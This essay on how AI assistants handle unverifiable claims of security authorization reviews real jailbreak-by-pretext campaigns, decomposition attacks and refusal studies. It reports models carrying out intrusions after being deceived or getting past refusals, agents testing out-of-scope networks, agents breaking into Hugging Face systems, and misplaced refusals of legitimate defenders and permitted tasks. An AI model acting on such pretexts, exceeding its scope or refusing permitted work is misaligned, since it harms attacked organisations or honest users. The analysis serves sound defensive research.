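A false story is easy to keep consistent in one message but harder over a long conversation, because it has to keep fitting the help the user needs. An assistant can test the story by asking about details that affect the task, such as what the client has excluded. Asking "are you authorized?" is much less useful, since an honest user and a liar would both answer yes. *FORK* (2026) includes instructions for a model that approves or rejects actions, which forbid it from suggesting anything a caller can merely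 assert. The model should instead point to independent evidence or a changed request.

### Two intruders who claimed to be testing

In two well-documented campaigns, attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

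The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the work as defensive testing. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work as an agent, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one successful break-in, Claude itself mapped the victim's complete internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, so there was no question about where the map came from.

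The false story protected the group for a time, but Anthropic says the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then took ten days to establish the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. A long run of actions against many organisations is harder to explain away than a single message, although a large testing company might also work for several clients at once.

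The second campaign hit Mexican government bodies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available material. The attacker said the work was for a bug bounty and asked Claude to run a penetration test on the federal tax authority. According to Thomson Reuters, the request included rules to avoid changes that could damage the system, which is ordinary in a real test, and to delete all logs.

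Claude objected to the second of these. In a transcript that Gambit gave to reporters, it called the instructions about deleting logs and hiding history red flags. It said that "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions" and that a genuine participant would have to document them for the report. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* cites Gambit's later finding that Claude kept questioning whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to make certain tools. The attacker eventually got past the refusals and used Claude in the break-ins.

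Claims Journal reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's strategy chief, said the AI produced thousands of reports with plans listing which internal targets to attack next and which passwords to use, much like the plan the intruder in the AWS case wanted. Gambit says the attacker also asked ChatGPT for help moving through networks, while OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts that broke its rules.

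The extent of the breach is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the findings. Independent evidence supports at least part of Gambit's account. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on Monterrey's water utility, and its report *AI in the Breach* concludes that Claude did most of the technical work there.

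In the Mexican case, the user's messages contradicted each other unusually clearly. A bug bounty pays for a report, so somebody who hopes to be paid has no reason to destroy the evidence. The bounty claim was also easier to check than most, since organisations that run open bounty programmes generally publish the rules. Claude was right to be suspicious based on what it could read, but that suspicion did not determine what it did next, so a better estimate of the user's intent would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

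### When the request arrives in pieces

A user can also avoid suspicion by splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, none of which would achieve it alone. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack. GTG-1002 worked this way, and Anthropic found that each technical task appeared legitimate in isolation.

An assistant that judges each message separately can miss evidence of malice that appears only when the messages are considered together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of honest users and 12% of malicious ones ask which machines can reach a backup server. The ratio is 1.2, so by Bayes' rule the chance of malice rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Four more such questions might each be just as uninformative. But perhaps only 0.1% of honest users would ask all five, compared with 5% of malicious ones. The ratio for the whole set would then be 50, and the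 chance of malice would be about a third.

Separate conversations make the problem worse because, as Isak and Dressman (2026) observe in *Magnet*, an agent starts afresh in each session while the attacker keeps everything from the previous ones. In their tests on nine models, splitting harmful tasks across sessions made attacks more successful on average, though two models were largely unaffected. They also argue for tracking what a user has obtained separately from what the user says it is for, because a stated purpose is part of the prompt and the user can rewrite it at will.

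Models can become more cautious when all the pieces of a task are visible in one conversation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on security requests, made either directly or at the end of a conversation that had worked through the task in stages. Full compliance fell from 74.2% for direct requests to 57.2% after the staged conversations. Some of this caution was misplaced, because full compliance with plainly harmless requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200.

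Most people who split up their work have no such plan. An engineer asks about one fault, reads the answer and asks about the next, and would find it odd to explain a whole migration in advance. Splitting up the work is therefore almost no evidence of a plan. The answers taken together can be informative, if the assistant or its provider can see enough of them.

### Should honest users have to prove anything?

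Most people who ask for help with a network are presumably honest (99 out of 100 users in the invented example), and many would resent having to prove it. Often they also have no convincing proof. The only IT worker at a small charity may have no scope document and no manager who knows what one is, while an intruder has a strong reason to prepare good paperwork. Demanding proof in the conversation could therefore favour intruders over honest users.

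As early as 2024, *CyberSecEval 2* noted that many requests in security tests, such as a request to scan a network for open services, could be read equally well as safe or unsafe. It proposed measuring a model's false refusal rate on harmless requests of this kind. Providers also invite security work. Anthropic advised security teams to try AI for finding weaknesses and responding to break-ins in the same announcement that described GTG-1002, and those teams will send maps, passwords and questions about attackers.

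This is a good argument against questioning everyone. Somebody who wants help reading a configuration file or dividing a network into zones should get it without presenting credentials. It is a weaker argument for providing a step-by-step plan to take over machines the user can't reach. The 1% figure describes users in general, and the people who send that particular request may include many more intruders. The organisation whose network is on the map also has an interest in the answer but no say in the conversation.

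If claims of permission are weak evidence, honest users should not need to make them. A network engineer who pastes in a map and asks a question should get roughly the same answer as one who first gives a job title and says they are authorized. An assistant that helped only the second engineer would reward people for knowing what to say, which intruders can learn as easily as anyone.

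## How models have treated claims of permission in tests

In two studies published in 2026, claims of permission appeared to have opposite effects on models' answers. In one, models refused legitimate defenders more often when the defenders said they had permission. In the other, most agents went ahead with work that their instructions described as permitted, even when the target appeared to be a real hospital or government website. In a third study, from November 2026, five models received the same requests with and without a claim of permission, and the results varied by model.

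### Student defenders who said they had permission

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Scale AI, examines how three models answered 2,390 messages from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its messages, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. All the messages came from defenders in a sanctioned event, so the researchers count every refusal as a false refusal. Some of the requests would worry a careful reader who didn't know where they came from, such as one student's request for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network.

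Models refused 21.8% of the messages that contained an authorization claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest that a claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie. But students may also have been more likely to mention the competition when asking for something risky, in which case the risky request, rather than the claim, could have caused the refusal.

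To separate the two, the researchers removed the claims from the messages and left the technical requests in place. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison, but still fairly weak. The published rates imply that only about 130 messages contained a claim, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals. The paper also describes rewriting messages that models had refused. If the researchers retested only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall would be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The paper doesn't describe a control in which the models received the original messages again.

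Attack vocabulary had a larger effect. Models refused 30.5% of messages with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Among the messages with attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0% of those that contained an authorization claim and 28.7% of those that didn't. The 50.0% figure is the least reliable in the paper, since the published rates imply that it is based on about ten messages.

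Refusals also varied by task. Models most often refused requests for system hardening (43.8%), which means changing a machine's settings to make it harder to break into. They also refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 22.7% of those to assess weaknesses and 18.9% of those about responding to a break-in, but none about reading logs. Hardening gives an attacker relatively little, and it is closely related to dividing a network into zones, which people often do with a network map.

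All these rates depend on a program that searched the messages and answers for set phrases. The program counted any answer containing "could be used for" as a refusal, though a helpful answer about a security tool might easily include that phrase. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. The true overall rate is therefore probably below 12.2%. The comparison between messages with and without claims of permission may be less affected, unless models add more warnings when a user mentions permission, which seems quite likely.

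The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict which messages a model would refuse. A classifier that checked only whether a message contained attack vocabulary or an authorization claim scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole message scored 0.827. Models apparently responded more to a message's general subject than to any single phrase in it.

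All three models date from 2024. Each conversation had only one message from the user, so a student had no chance to explain. Extra caution towards people who claim permission would be easier to defend if it stopped many intruders, but the data contain no malicious requests, so they can't show whether it does.

### Agents that tested realistic websites

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), from the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, studied both when AI agents would refuse and what they could do. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* describes their tests of eight models that could run commands without approval. The 29 tasks involved flaws in government, healthcare, electricity and transport websites.

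The tasks had three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent worked on a bare practice server with an obvious flaw. At the medium level, the researchers put the same types of flaw into detailed pages that blended into an organisation's real website. At the hard level, they added no flaws. They asked the agent to examine an existing feature of a real website and write a plan for assessing its security, but did not allow it to attack anything.

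Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time at the medium level. The table shows each model's refusal rate at the medium and hard levels. The last column comes from a separate check in which Jones and colleagues showed each model what it had seen on first contact with a hard-level target and asked whether the system was real or a test.

| Model | Refused at medium level | Refused at hard level (plan only) | Judged hard-level target to be real |
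|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 13% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 21% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% or less | 0% | 60% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 5% or less | 0% | 75% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 5% or less | 4% | 44% |

The researchers wanted an agent to look at the target, recognise a real system and then refuse. That happened in 18 of the 800 medium-level runs, 13 of them with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the strictest model, with 62 refusals in all, but about four in five of those were reactions to the request, made before it had found out what the target was.

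The same habit also led models to refuse harmless tasks. In one version of the easy level, a harmless practice server looked as if it belonged to a real organisation. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one of those tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of them. But both Claude models refused nothing at the medium level, where the websites were real. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13% of the harmless tasks and scored highest on the researchers' measure of usefulness, but they attributed this to a general tendency not to refuse rather than to good judgement.

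Of the three levels, the hard one is closest to a request for an operational plan. Six models never refused it, and GPT-5.2's refusals fell from 62% to 13%. Jones and colleagues attribute the low refusal rates largely to the task, which only required the agent to gather information and write a plan. When asked, most models could tell that the target was real, so ignorance doesn't explain why they continued.

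When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they had complied, the models often cited the stated scope. Such explanations are poor evidence of what led to a decision. At the hard level, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that nobody had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to recognise that the user might misuse its help. It apologised and asked for documents proving authorization, but it had already done the work, and the researchers point out that a user could easily have forged the documents.

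### Red, yellow and green targets

Jones and colleagues propose sorting targets into three classes. An agent should always refuse to help attack a red target, which for now means anything in government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, because an unauthorized test there could injure people or disrupt society. It should always help with a green target, such as a practice server or a hacking competition. Everything else is yellow, and whether to help depends on the context. All the tasks in their test involved red sectors, so they count every refusal at the medium and hard levels as correct, regardless of any claim of permission in the instructions.

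Under a fixed rule for red targets, an intruder gains nothing by inventing a claim of permission, because no claim can change the answer. But hospitals and government agencies hire penetration testers, and the pending US health rule would require hospitals to have a test every year. Under the red rule, those testers would have to work without the agent or use a less restricted one, so the organisations that most need testing would get less help. The researchers offer the list as a starting point and expect policymakers and security professionals to refine it.

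The yellow class is harder to use because the proposal doesn't settle how an agent should decide cases within it. The class includes most security work, and probably most of the networks in maps like the one in the AWS case.

The researchers also propose that agents examine the environment before deciding whether to help. An agent would first work out what sort of system the target is from what it reveals about itself, such as the security certificate that identifies a website. It would then decide using both that evidence and the user's stated purpose. This could correct both errors in their test, because the agent would help with a practice server that merely looked official and would notice that a supposed exercise involved a working hospital website.

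The check would be less useful for judging permission. It might establish that a server belongs to a hospital, but that would be true whether the user was a hired tester or an intruder. A user who controls the agent's environment may also be able to influence what the agent finds. An assistant that only writes text can examine only the map the user supplied.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. *Defensive Refusal Bias* compares messages with and without a claim of permission, while Jones and colleagues mainly report how often models refused when the instructions already described the work as permitted. Without matching runs that left the permission out, nobody can tell whether it made the agents more willing to comply. Models in the competition study also still answered nearly four in five of the messages that claimed permission.

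The models' age probably accounts for some of the difference. The competition study used models from 2024, while the agent study used models mostly from late 2025 or early 2026, and developers had time in between to reduce false refusals. But age can't be the whole explanation, because in the agent study GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the medium-level tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5, a model of about the same age, refused none.

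Another possibility is that models are less cautious when they work as agents. A chat model has to answer a single message, and refusing is one of the few things it can do if it is unsure. An agent can start with something harmless, such as loading a page, and continue in small steps without reaching an obvious point to stop. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* is consistent with this. The May 2026 study ran four models 400 times on a task described as authorized penetration testing and found no lasting refusals. A direct test would give the same model the same request both as a chat assistant and as an agent, but none of these studies did that.

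The wording differed too. Students under attack wrote hurried messages, some full of attack vocabulary, and mentioned their team or the competition in passing. The agents' instructions sounded like a professional engagement. If models react to the general impression a message makes, as the classifier results suggest, the claims in the agents' instructions may look more respectable.

Agents seem to refuse planning tasks less often than tasks that require them to act. GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21% of the medium-level tasks and none of the planning tasks. But the planning tasks also had different targets and no known flaws, which may account for some of the gap. The distinction between planning and acting doesn't explain the competition results either, because those models could only give advice and still refused some requests.

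Neither study gave a model a map of an organisation's internal network. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that internal systems are the more serious targets and that this kind of test largely can't reach them. Their planning tasks involved public websites that the agent could inspect itself. The tasks included no working passwords and didn't ask the agent to take over further machines. A model that readily plans an assessment of a public web page might be more careful with the request in the AWS case, or it might treat that request as another planning task.

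### The same requests with and without a claim

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a claim on recent models. In their November 2026 test, the researchers made three separate requests for each of 430 software flaws. They asked the model to explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit that turns the flaw into an attack. Three security experts scored each proof of concept by how much work it would leave for an attacker. The researchers counted the explanations and the lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

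For 50 of the flaws, they also added a short opening to the requests that introduced the user as a student with an assignment, a member of the software's own security team, a penetration tester working for a client, or a researcher running a benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved much as they did without an introduction.

The other two models changed in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, down from 53.4% without an introduction to between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, depending on the story. It refused every risky request with or without an introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, down from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. More false refusals and more compliance with risky requests, which appeared to conflict in the earlier studies, therefore both occur among models from the same year.

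The smallest of these changes for each model amounts to only two or three answers, since the subset contained 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones, and each model received each request once. The largest change, a drop of 26 refusals for GPT-5.6 Terra, is hard to attribute to chance.

Since anyone can type a claim of permission, ignoring it is arguably the best of the three reactions. But the models that ignored it were not necessarily good judges of risk. On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk demonstrations and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, the reverse of what a careful assistant would do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused almost nothing.

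Five of the seven closed models, meaning those available only through their developers' services, refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests of the five. It refused five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw but all 157 requests for lower-risk demonstrations, so it seems to have refused demonstrations regardless of their risk.

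### Filters around the model

Saebo and colleagues found that 99.5% of closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request or pass it to an older model. In these products, the effect of an authorization claim depends mainly on how the filter treats it, so training the model to judge claims better would change little unless the filter changed too.

Anthropic's tests give some idea of how a model behaves without them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which the model worked as a coding agent without the extra safeguards used in production. It received 61 malicious requests and 61 harmless or dual-use ones, ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others, which included network reconnaissance and reading the results of a penetration test. These requests may have been easier to tell apart than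 those in *CyberDualEval*, because Anthropic had already sorted them by whether they break its rules.

Anthropic has decided that a claim of permission should make no difference for some work. It lists penetration testing and moving between machines among the activities it expected to block for Claude Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors". Under that policy, a hired tester who truthfully describes a contract gets the same answer as an intruder who invents one, which is a real drawback for honest testers the company has not checked.

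OpenAI has also accepted more false refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company expected the new safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately wants. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Astra refusing to help someone find and repair a flaw because it mistakes the request for an attack.

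In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a security evaluation when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models, which it could run on its own machines. Its incident responders had an obvious right to protect their own network, but the refusals forced them to change tools during the emergency.

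### Permission that comes from the system

A claim of permission made in the conversation is weak evidence, so mishandling it can be excusable. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed that excuse by having the surrounding software state who was asking and what they were allowed to do. It tested ten models from spring 2026 as office agents on 135 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send out a client's contact list. The two versions are identical except that the software labels the memo as the work of a verified colleague in the first and of an unverified outsider in the second. The agent passes only if it sends the list in the first version and declines in the second.

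Without the labels, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs, but only by chance, because they couldn't tell the two versions apart. With the labels and a list of what the user was allowed to do, they passed 49%. In most of the remaining failures, the models refused a permitted request or didn't act on it. They failed to carry out 37% of permitted requests, and when they gave a reason, it was most often that the information was sensitive. Siu and colleagues calculate that even a program that blocked every forbidden action would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because it can't make an unwilling agent act.

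Office work is very different from penetration testing, but the result suggests that better evidence of permission won't be enough by itself. A model that hesitates over personnel files even when the system confirms the user's rights might well also hesitate over a network map and working passwords.

Agents can also go beyond a permission they have accepted. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes penetration testers working with language models that were given the scope at the start. In one session, the tester asked the model to check connections to two permitted parts of a network. The model found a third part and began testing it without asking. In another, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next step and the tester selected it. The model took the selection as authorization and continued even after recognising that the network was outside the original scope. Anyone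 using such an agent therefore has to check each new target against the signed scope before agreeing to it.

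## Choosing a reply by what the answer would do

An assistant that can't tell who sent a network map can still work out what its answer would be useful for. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 paper by Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, builds a method on this idea. It argues that a model should base its refusals on a request's technical content rather than the user's stated purpose.

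In the paper's opening example, three leading models each received a request to use a set of cloud login details to find files that seemed to hold passwords, copy them elsewhere and then clear the logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when it asked for the same actions with a different opening. Few intruders state their intent, so refusing only when they do protects hardly anyone. This is one example, not a measured rate, but it fits the other evidence that models react to how a message sounds. Three leading models also refused to help collect posts from websites that try to block automated copying, which most people would consider less harmful than the cloud request.

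### Five ratings for a request

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions. To develop these dimensions, security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and plainly malicious requests and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different answers, and used each pair to redefine a dimension or add one.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest level | Highest level |
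|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none | Full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is malicious | Negligible or none | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer contains | Non-expert | Expert, with ten or more years' experience |
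| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve an organisation's defences | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make the request | Extremely rare, or no legitimate use | Extremely common |

The paper shows how the first rating rises through a series of requests about one private codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing a program to exploit those flaws contributes meaningfully, and going on to find targets and attack them is close to full automation. The rating depends on how much work an attacker would have left, not on the number of steps.

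A technically complex answer gives an unskilled intruder expertise they couldn't easily find with a web search, but it gives the same expertise to a small charity with no security staff. Linder and colleagues rate the expertise in the answer, so the assistant doesn't have to guess how skilled the user is.

The ratings can separate requests that a list of attack methods would group together. The paper includes two requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on Windows computers and the other on a Cisco network device, and ATT&CK puts them in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request lower for risk and complexity. Ordinary Windows software commonly starts this way, and antivirus programs would probably catch a malicious case. Fewer people have an honest reason to do it on the Cisco device, where an intruder would also be harder to detect.

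Someone still has to choose a policy that turns the ratings into decisions. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under it, an assistant would refuse to review a company's domain name settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Under the most permissive, the assistant would help stop a network monitor from raising alerts about out-of-hours transfers to one range of addresses, which looks very much like covering for data theft. Linder and colleagues offer these policies only as illustrations and say that the strictest would certainly block too much. The permissive policy's result is more worrying, and it follows from the experts' judgment that silencing the alerts would contribute only minimally to an attack.

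Those ratings are opinions, and the paper's experts disagreed about some of them. Some thought that a particular way of extracting data needed several years' experience, while others thought a relative beginner could do it. Expected frequency is the least reliable dimension, because each expert judges it from the places they have worked. Linder and colleagues think that usage data should replace these guesses. The framework also has no rating for how often malicious users make the same request. They suggest adding one, since the ratio between the two frequencies, which Bayes' rule uses, may matter more than how often honest users make the request.

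Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, describes two further limits. People currently have to rate every request by hand, and the framework assesses each message separately, so it can miss an attack that was split into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002's was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI sets out how its models should make these decisions in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that it made the change because models take more consequential actions than before and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Minimizing harm is one of five values in the new version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for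 the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, which is close to asking what an answer would do.

A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends. This context will help more in working out a regular user's preferences than in checking whether a stranger has permission, since the stranger wrote the conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The new one tells models to seek clarification when they need it or offer safer alternatives. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and a request for a plan based on somebody's network map is a difficult case.

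An earlier version, published in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), gives the example of a father of two who describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model can't check his description, and OpenAI rules out persuasion tailored to him because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The same reasoning applies to an intruder who pretends to be a network's administrator. OpenAI also allows no "good cause" exception for restricted content, even when the research purpose seems legitimate. That rule doesn't settle which security help counts as restricted content, and on dual-use information in general OpenAI wrote only that it was still looking for the right balance.

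The October 2025 version lets models translate, summarise or reformat restricted text that the user has supplied, because a user who already has the text gains little from the change. Models may not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions. OpenAI did not write this rule for network maps, but it suggests a useful distinction. Putting a map's contents into a table gives an intruder almost nothing new, while working out a path from one machine to another gives them the part they lacked.

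Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes nearest to a general method for handling requests that Claude can't verify. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the help. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the help. Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, instead judges breaking into a system by whether the owner authorized it. That is the right rule for judging a customer afterwards, but during the conversation Claude usually can't tell whether the customer has authorization.

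Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For the network map, both approaches lead to much the same weighing of consequences. Neither company's document proves what a model will do. OpenAI concedes that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this line and adds that only use will show how closely the models follow the spec.

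### One map, four requests

Suppose a firm's network map shows 60 machines: 42 office computers, 11 servers, two backup servers, and five firewalls and switches. Whoever exported the map left two passwords in it. Four people send this map to an assistant, each with a different request and no explanation.

The table rates the requests on Linder and colleagues' scales. The ratings are illustrative, though Linder and colleagues do give the top rating for defensive benefit to a larger job that includes segmentation.

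| | Segmentation plan | Ranking of exposures to fix | Test-management plan | Route to machines the user can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Minimal | None or almost none | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | Negligible | High |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner | Apprentice | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Essential | Significant | Moderate | Moderate |
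| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite common | Occasional | Quite uncommon |
| Reply | Help | Help in part | Ask, and help | Decline, and offer defensive help |

#### The segmentation plan

The assistant should simply help, because the plan would be of little use to an intruder. A good answer would sort the 60 machines into zones, such as office computers, servers, backups and the equipment that runs the network, and list the connections each zone needs. It would then put the changes in order, starting with the backup servers because losing them would do the most damage, and explain how to undo each change if something stops working.

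#### The ranking of exposures

Here the honest user wants to know what to repair first, but an intruder could use the same list to find the weakest points. The assistant can make its answer less useful to an intruder by ranking repairs instead of attacks. It would explain the order, give the fix for each item and a way to confirm that it worked, and leave out instructions for exploiting the weaknesses. The honest user loses very little, because they seldom need to exploit a weakness before fixing it.

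Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) suggests being stricter about newly public flaws than about old ones that most organisations have already repaired. That is reasonable for a general question, but a network map may show that this particular firm never repaired an old flaw, which can then be as useful to an intruder as a new one. Linder and colleagues leave open whether to rate an answer by the worst attack it could support or by an average. For a list of one firm's weaknesses, the worst case seems the safer choice.

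#### The test-management plan

This user wants to plan the scope, safety limits and final report of a penetration test. The plan depends on facts that aren't on the map, such as which machines the client has excluded and who can stop the test. The assistant should ask for them, but it can draft the plan in the meantime, leaving blanks for the dates, exclusions and emergency contacts. The draft can include a reporting schedule, which would be of almost no use to an intruder, and suggest that testers avoid the backup servers until someone has checked that the firm can restore its data.

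#### The route

The fourth user asks how to get from a machine they can use to others they can't reach. The assistant should not say which machines to go through, in what order, or how the passwords could help. It should also avoid confirming that a route exists, since an intruder could use that alone to decide whether to keep trying.

The assistant can still offer to help restrict access to those machines, decide which logins there should raise an alarm, and replace the two passwords. If the user is an engineer who is locked out, the assistant can help them ask the system's owner or the hosting company to restore access. A hired tester may accept help defining the test's scope or writing the report.

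The assistant should say plainly that it is leaving out the route. A deliberately poor plan that looks complete might lead a tester to tell the client that no route exists, when the assistant never tried to find one.

### How sure an assistant needs to be

The four replies differ because the same doubt about a user matters more for some answers than for others. Let p be the chance that the user is malicious, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user, and H the harm if the user is malicious. Both B and H measure the difference from refusing. The expected benefit of answering is then (1 − p) × B and the expected harm is p × H. Helping is better than refusing as long as the benefit is larger, which is true whenever p is below this threshold:

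p* = B / (B + H)

If an answer is worth 1 unit to an honest user and does 50 units of harm when the user is malicious, an assistant should refuse when it thinks the chance of malice is more than 1/51, or about 2%. Nearly everyone it turned away at that level would be honest.

The next table applies the formula to the four requests. All the figures are invented, and those for the ranking assume that the answer doesn't explain how to exploit each weakness.

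| Request | B | H | Threshold p* | Estimated chance of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation plan | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1% |
| Ranking of exposures to fix | 2 | 6 | 25% | 3% |
| Test-management plan | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 3% |
| Route to machines the user can't reach | 1 | 50 | 2% | 20% |

The thresholds differ mainly because of H. An assistant could help with a segmentation plan even if it thought the user was more likely than not to be an intruder. For the route, the threshold is far lower, and the estimated chance of malice is higher because fewer honest people ask for a route.

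If a thousand people ask for the route and 200 of them are malicious, a full answer to everyone produces 800 units of benefit and 10,000 of harm. To bring a 20% chance of malice down to the threshold, the assistant would need evidence that is 12.5 times as common among honest senders as among malicious ones. A claim of permission isn't strong enough, because anyone can type one, but checks outside the conversation might be.

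The estimate of p matters as much as the estimate of the harm. If only 1% of the people who asked for the route were malicious, the formula would favour providing it. A developer who put the harm at 200 units instead of 50 would get a threshold of 0.5% and still refuse. When one person would help and another wouldn't, the formula shows which estimates they disagree about, but not whose are right.

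An answer can pass the threshold and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that adding exploit instructions to the ranking raised its benefit slightly, from 2 to 2.2, and its harm from 6 to 40. The threshold for this fuller answer would be about 5%, and the estimated chance of malice is 3%, so it would still be better than a refusal. But its expected value would be about 0.9 units, compared with 1.8 for the ranking without the instructions. An assistant therefore has to compare all the replies it could give, and the best one is often partial help.

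By the same comparison, a bare refusal is a poor reply to the fourth request. If the defensive help is worth half a unit to an honest user and could do half a unit of harm in malicious hands, its expected value at a 20% chance of malice is 0.3 units, compared with zero for a bare refusal.

The assistant should also take the user's earlier requests into account. Suppose the fourth user, after a refusal, asks for the ranking of exposures instead. The chance of malice is still around 20%, only slightly below the ranking's threshold of 25%, so one more warning sign could justify refusing the ranking too. It would still be well below the threshold for the segmentation plan. An honest tester could therefore carry on with other work, but an intruder couldn't get the refused information just by giving it a more respectable name.

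One objection to the formula is that it adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. The user receives the benefit, while most of the harm falls on the organisation whose network is mapped, and that organisation hasn't agreed to the risk. A developer who thinks this matters can count harm to outsiders more heavily, which lowers the threshold.

### When a question helps

A clarifying question is worth asking if the answer would change what the assistant does and a false answer wouldn't get an intruder anything dangerous. Asking which connections the payroll server needs meets both conditions, because a true answer improves the segmentation plan and a made-up one leaves an intruder with a plan that doesn't fit the network. The question about excluded machines works the same way.

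Asking the fourth user whether they have permission fails on both counts, since nearly everyone would say yes and an intruder who said yes would get the route. Asking for more detail, such as a client's name, a date and a signed scope, doesn't solve this, because it tells an intruder what to invent. Someone whose first story fails can also try again in a new conversation.

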